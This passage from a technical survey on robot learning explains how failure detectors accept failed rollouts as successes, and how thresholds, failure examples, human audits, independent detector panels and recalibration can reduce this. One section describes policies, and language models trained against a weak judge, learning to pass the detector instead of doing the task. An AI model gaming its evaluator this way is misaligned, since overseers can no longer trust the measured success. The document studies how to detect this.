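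Direct evidence is missing for the neural policies that robotics labs train. None of these studies filters such a policy's rollouts with a real detector, measures how often the detector accepts each kind of failure, and then counts those failures after retraining. Guan and colleagues used a controller with only a few settings, and Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The studies of self-improvement loops with VLM labels reported overall success but did not break down failures by type. Wan and colleagues found that researchers rarely report both a detector's agreement with people and the performance of the policy it helped train.

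Measuring how false positives affect the success rate would take many trials. Even with error-free labels, Kripner and Straka gained at most about three points from filtered behaviour cloning, and detecting a difference that small takes more than 3,000 rollouts of each policy. A rise in wrong-object failures from 10% to 30% would be detectable with about 60 rollouts of each, if someone recorded which drawer the robot opened.

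## How can false positives be found and reduced before training?

Raising the detector's threshold is the quickest way to keep failures out of the training data. For the policy that succeeds in 20% of its rollouts, a stricter threshold might lower the detector's true-positive rate from 90% to 60% and its false-positive rate from 10% to 2%. The table shows what the detector would then accept from 1,000 rollouts.

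| Threshold | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Total accepted | Failures among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 180 | 80 | 260 | 31% |
| Strict | 120 | 16 | 136 | 12% |

These rates are invented, but a stricter threshold always discards some successes if their scores overlap with those of failures. In this example, it roughly halves the number of rollouts kept, and 60 of the 124 it removes are real successes. To keep 180 successes again, the robot would need 1,500 rollouts instead of 1,000. At two and a half minutes per rollout, as in the OpenVLA evaluation, the extra 500 would take about 21 hours.

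### Which successes a strict threshold loses

The strict threshold discards the successes with the lowest scores, perhaps because the arm blocked the view or the scene looked unfamiliar. Suppose the cabinet stood at an angle in 60 of the policy's 200 successes. The lenient threshold accepts 90% of the successes in either position, so 54 of the 180 accepted successes (30%) show an angled cabinet. If the strict threshold accepts 75% of the successes with a straight cabinet but only 25% of those with an angled one, the overall rate is still 60%, but the next policy gets only 15 examples of the harder, angled position among 120 successes (12.5%).

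A lab could set a separate threshold for each cabinet position, but it would then accept more failures from the harder position. The filtering studies weren't designed to measure this narrowing, so it's hard to say how serious it is in practice.

Raising the threshold also does little to remove failures that score as high as successes. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, for example, filtering at Robometer's recommended threshold would have discarded a larger share of the successes than of the wrong-object failures.

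### Giving the detector examples of failure

Changing how a detector ranks such failures requires new information. Tian and colleagues tested whether examples of failure help a general VLM, without any retraining. They used GVL with GPT-5 to score RoboArena rollouts and added more and more information to the prompt:

1. **Text:** A language model condensed the human evaluators' comments on each task into a short list of common failures, such as grasping the right object but not releasing it.
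2. **Videos:** The prompt also included frames from real rollouts that failed in these ways.
3. **Dense labels:** The prompt also gave a score for each moment of a failed rollout.

RoboArena has no scores for individual moments, so the team generated them. GPT-5 scored a pair of rollouts ten times, and the team kept a set of scores that ranked the two in the same order as the human evaluator. The team used the worse rollout's scores as the example.

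Text alone barely changed how often the model ranked rollouts as people did. Adding videos improved agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up or pushing an object, where failures tend to be obvious, but didn't help with the hardest tasks, such as using tools. With dense labels, agreement improved by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

The paper argues that such data reduces false positives, but it gives no false-positive rate for any of the three steps. Its evidence is two examples. In one, text and a failure video were enough to bring the scores close to zero after the robot failed. In the other, a robot dropped a wiper, and the scores fell sharply only when the prompt included dense labels. Agreement with human rankings can't replace a false-positive rate, because it can also improve when the model gets better at ranking two failures or two successes against each other.

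The examples came from the same tasks as the test rollouts, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would help on a new task. The team excluded from its test the rollouts that supplied goal images for another model, but the paper doesn't mention doing the same for the failure examples. Pouring and tool use together cover only 77 tasks, so part of that gain could be due to chance. Still, a lab that has a few recorded failures of its own task can try the method with little effort.

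### Where to get real failures

Public datasets contain few failures, partly because a robot has to act out each one, which is slow and sometimes damages the robot. A language-model developer, by contrast, can generate thousands of bad answers in parallel. Laboratories also had a reason to discard failures, since they wanted expert demonstrations for imitation learning. Tian and colleagues ask companies and laboratories to keep the failures that already occur during testing and routine use.

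Some robot datasets now include failures. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboMIND has about 5,000 failed recordings of human-operated robots, labelled by cause. Navasardyan and colleagues point to REASSEMBLE, which has 516 real failures in assembly tasks, and ArmnetBench, where an operator beside the robot grades each rollout as successful, suboptimal or failed. RoboArena and RoboChallenge include failures by learned policies. These numbers are still tiny compared with the roughly one million demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment. Simulators can produce many failures with exact labels, but a detector trained on these failures may learn the simulator's appearance and its particular set of mistakes.

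The fine-tuned failure detectors did poorly on FailBench, so training on more failures doesn't guarantee a better detector. The most useful failures are therefore probably those of the lab's own policy, recorded on the lab's own robot and cameras. The policy produces them anyway, so the main work is having someone label them.

### Better views of the same attempt

Giving a detector more camera views can also reduce its mistakes. Liang and colleagues tested five models that accept several cameras as separate inputs. All five did better with a poor main view plus two other views than with a good main view alone. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views tiled into one image, didn't improve. The test measured whether models could distinguish rises in progress from falls, so it's only indirect evidence that extra cameras reduce false positives.

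Cropping costs even less because it needs no new hardware. Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the input to the part of the image needed to judge the outcome, which raised their best detector's balanced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Longer reasoning didn't reduce the models' bias towards accepting ambiguous attempts, and wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning than right ones.

A second check can remove far more failures if it uses a different sensor that shows what the first check missed. In Bedi's simulated peg task, 32% of the attempts that passed the robot's own check had failed. At the error rates Bedi measured, adding a camera-based check would reduce that share to about 3%, while adding a check based on joint data would reduce it to about 17%. A real camera would probably help less than the simulated one.

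### Withholding a score when the match is poor

*RARM* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a progress estimator that comes closer to abstaining than the models tested on RRM-Bench-1K, because it ignores moments it can't confidently match to a successful demonstration.

RARM compares the robot's last five frames with every five-frame clip from a single demonstration. Each of these clips has a progress value π based on its position in the demonstration, so the clip halfway through has a value of 50%. If clip j is the best match and g is the strength of that match, the progress estimate p is:

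- pₜ = πⱼ if g ≥ δⱼ and πⱼ > pₜ₋₁
- pₜ = pₜ₋₁ otherwise

The robot gets a reward of 1 whenever the progress estimate p rises and 0 otherwise. The confidence threshold δⱼ is set by comparing clips of the demonstration with one another, so it needs no examples of failure or extra labels. Suppose the estimate is 45% and the robot pulls the drawer at an angle that the demonstration doesn't show. The closest clip may show an open drawer, at 90% progress, but if the match is too weak to meet the threshold, the estimate stays at 45%.

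Yang and colleagues trained the comparison network on ordinary videos. It learned to match clips from the same part of a video and to separate them from clips of other parts, other videos and reversed motion.

The most direct evidence for the gate is a single pair of cloth-folding rollouts. The failed rollout received half as much reward as the successful one with the gate, and 1.89 times as much without it. With GVL, Robometer, Robo-Dopamine and VIP, it received between 0.82 and 0.97 times as much. In two simulated tasks, policies did worse without the gate, but they also did worse when the gate was too strict, because it then blocked real progress.

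Yang and colleagues also used RARM as a reward on real robots to improve π0 on four tasks, with 90 practice rollouts each. The resulting policies succeeded in 102 of 120 test rollouts, compared with 54 after training with Robometer's reward, 64 with a reward only for success and 19 before training. They didn't test a version without the gate, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from withholding scores.

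The team also did not test RARM as a data filter. A lab could use it to accept only rollouts that confidently match the end of the demonstration. However, the estimate can never fall, so a robot that opened the drawer and then knocked it shut would keep its full score. A robot that succeeded by a different method might never match the demonstration and would look like a failure. The gate also gives the same output for "no progress" and "no confident match", which a person reviewing the data would want to tell apart.

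### Sending doubtful rollouts to a person

A detector with two thresholds can make that distinction. It accepts rollouts above the strict threshold, rejects those below the lenient one, and sends the rest to a person. In the first example, the person would review 124 rollouts and, if every judgment is correct, keep 60 successes and remove 64 failures. The final dataset would have 180 successes, as many as with the lenient threshold alone, and only 16 failures (8%). At half a minute per video, the review takes about an hour, compared with 21 hours of robot time to replace the successes lost with the strict threshold alone.

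This looks like a good tradeoff, but the proposal has no robot results. Existing systems mostly ask for help while the robot is still working. Liang and colleagues mention Reward-DAgger, which uses Robometer's scores to decide when a person should take over. That can prevent a failure and produce a useful correction, but it doesn't check the labels of finished rollouts. Human review of doubtful cases also misses any failure that the detector accepts confidently, so reviewers won't see the 16 remaining failures even if most of them show the wrong drawer.

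### Auditing the accepted rollouts

To find confident mistakes, someone has to watch a random sample of all the rollouts the detector accepted, including the highest-scoring ones. In the earlier drawer example, 41% of the accepted rollouts were failures, so a sample of 50 would contain about 20 failures, 15 of them with the wrong drawer. The estimated failure rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is imprecise but enough to show that the dataset has a serious problem.

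The type of each failure matters as much as the number of failures. A reviewer who writes down only "failed" would miss that almost three quarters of the failures have the same cause. Knowing the cause, the lab can collect hard negatives with the wrong drawer or check every accepted rollout for that one mistake. It can also use the labels in Luo and colleagues' check for whether training will make wrong-object failures more common. Rare types need larger samples. A failure that makes up 2% of the accepted rollouts has about a 64% chance of appearing in a sample of 50, and a 95% chance in a sample of 150.

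Reviewers shouldn't see the detector's verdict or its explanation, since either could sway them. Wan and colleagues also recommend reporting how often two annotators agree, which requires two people to label some of the same videos. Reviewing a small sample of rejected rollouts also shows whether the threshold is discarding successes from particular scenes.

A lab with only 260 accepted rollouts might as well watch them all, which would take a little over two hours at half a minute each. Reviewing only a sample becomes necessary at the scale of RoboCat, whose fine-tuned policies produced about 112,000 rollouts. About a third of those counted as successes, and watching them at the same rate would take more than 300 hours.

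AutoEval showed that an audit can find the cause of false successes, which in that case was failed resets. But that audit concerned evaluation, and none of the filtering studies measured how much a policy improves when people correct its training data after an audit.

### Detectors that had no part in the selection

Wan and colleagues propose rescoring the accepted rollouts with a panel of other detectors that the policy has never trained against. At each checkpoint, the lab records the share of accepted rollouts that the panel rejects. If that share rises, the policy may be learning to pass the detector it trains against instead of doing the task.

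They also suggest measuring how much of the apparent improvement the panel confirms:

confirmed share = improvement measured by the panel / improvement measured by the training detector

If the policy's success rate rises from 40% to 80% according to the training detector but only from 40% to 50% according to the panel, the panel confirms a quarter of the improvement. This ratio becomes unreliable when the training detector measures only a small improvement, so the survey recommends reporting both numbers. Wan and colleagues report no robot results for this method. Their evidence comes from language models trained against a weak judge. Independent judges did not confirm some of the gains, and the gap widened during training.

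The main weakness of combining detectors is that they can make the same errors. Suppose a second detector also accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Requiring both to accept a rollout would reduce the 80 accepted failures to 8 if their errors were independent, but would leave all 80 if their errors were identical. The general-purpose VLMs on RRM-Bench-1K missed nearly all wrong placements when given the whole video, so a panel of these models would probably accept most wrong placements too. A panel whose detectors use different cameras or training data seems more promising, but a lab should still compare its verdicts with human labels.

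The panel also loses its independence if the lab uses it to choose the training data. Later policies can then inherit the panel's mistakes, so the lab would need to keep at least one detector out of data selection.

### Why an old calibration stops holding

A lab can use labelled failures to choose a threshold with a known false-positive rate. If it collects 99 failed rollouts at random and sets the threshold at their fifth-highest score, the next failure has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it. This is an example of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. The guarantee requires the new failure to come from the same pool as the old ones, a condition called exchangeability.

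Finding false positives also requires data from failures. Several failure detectors, such as FAIL-Detect, calibrate their thresholds on successful rollouts alone, which limits how often they reject a success but not how often they accept a failure. Tian and colleagues use this point to argue that better uncertainty estimates could not replace failure data.

Training a new policy changes the mix of failures that the detector has to classify, so the false-positive rate can change even if the detector stays the same. In the drawer example, the detector accepts wrong-drawer failures far more often than other failures. At first, only one failure in eight involves the wrong drawer, and the overall false-positive rate is about 16%. If the next policy reproduces the mix of failures that the detector accepted, almost three quarters of its failures involve the wrong drawer, and the false-positive rate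 rises to about 66%. In the simulated experiment by Guan and colleagues, a detector's error rate also changed along with the policy.

Filtering changes the pool of rollouts even if the policy stays the same. Suppose a progress estimator's error margin contains the true progress in 90% of 1,000 rollouts, so it is wrong for 100. If the filter accepts 260 rollouts, including 60 of those 100, perhaps because overestimated progress helped them pass, the margin is right for only 77% of the accepted data.

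Wan and colleagues conclude that a one-time correction no longer holds after the next round of training. The practical fix is to label a fresh random sample from each new policy and choose the threshold again, which adds perhaps a hundred labels per round. Some conformal methods instead recalibrate as new outcomes arrive, but their guarantee holds only over a long run of data, so it offers little protection in the first rounds after a policy changes.
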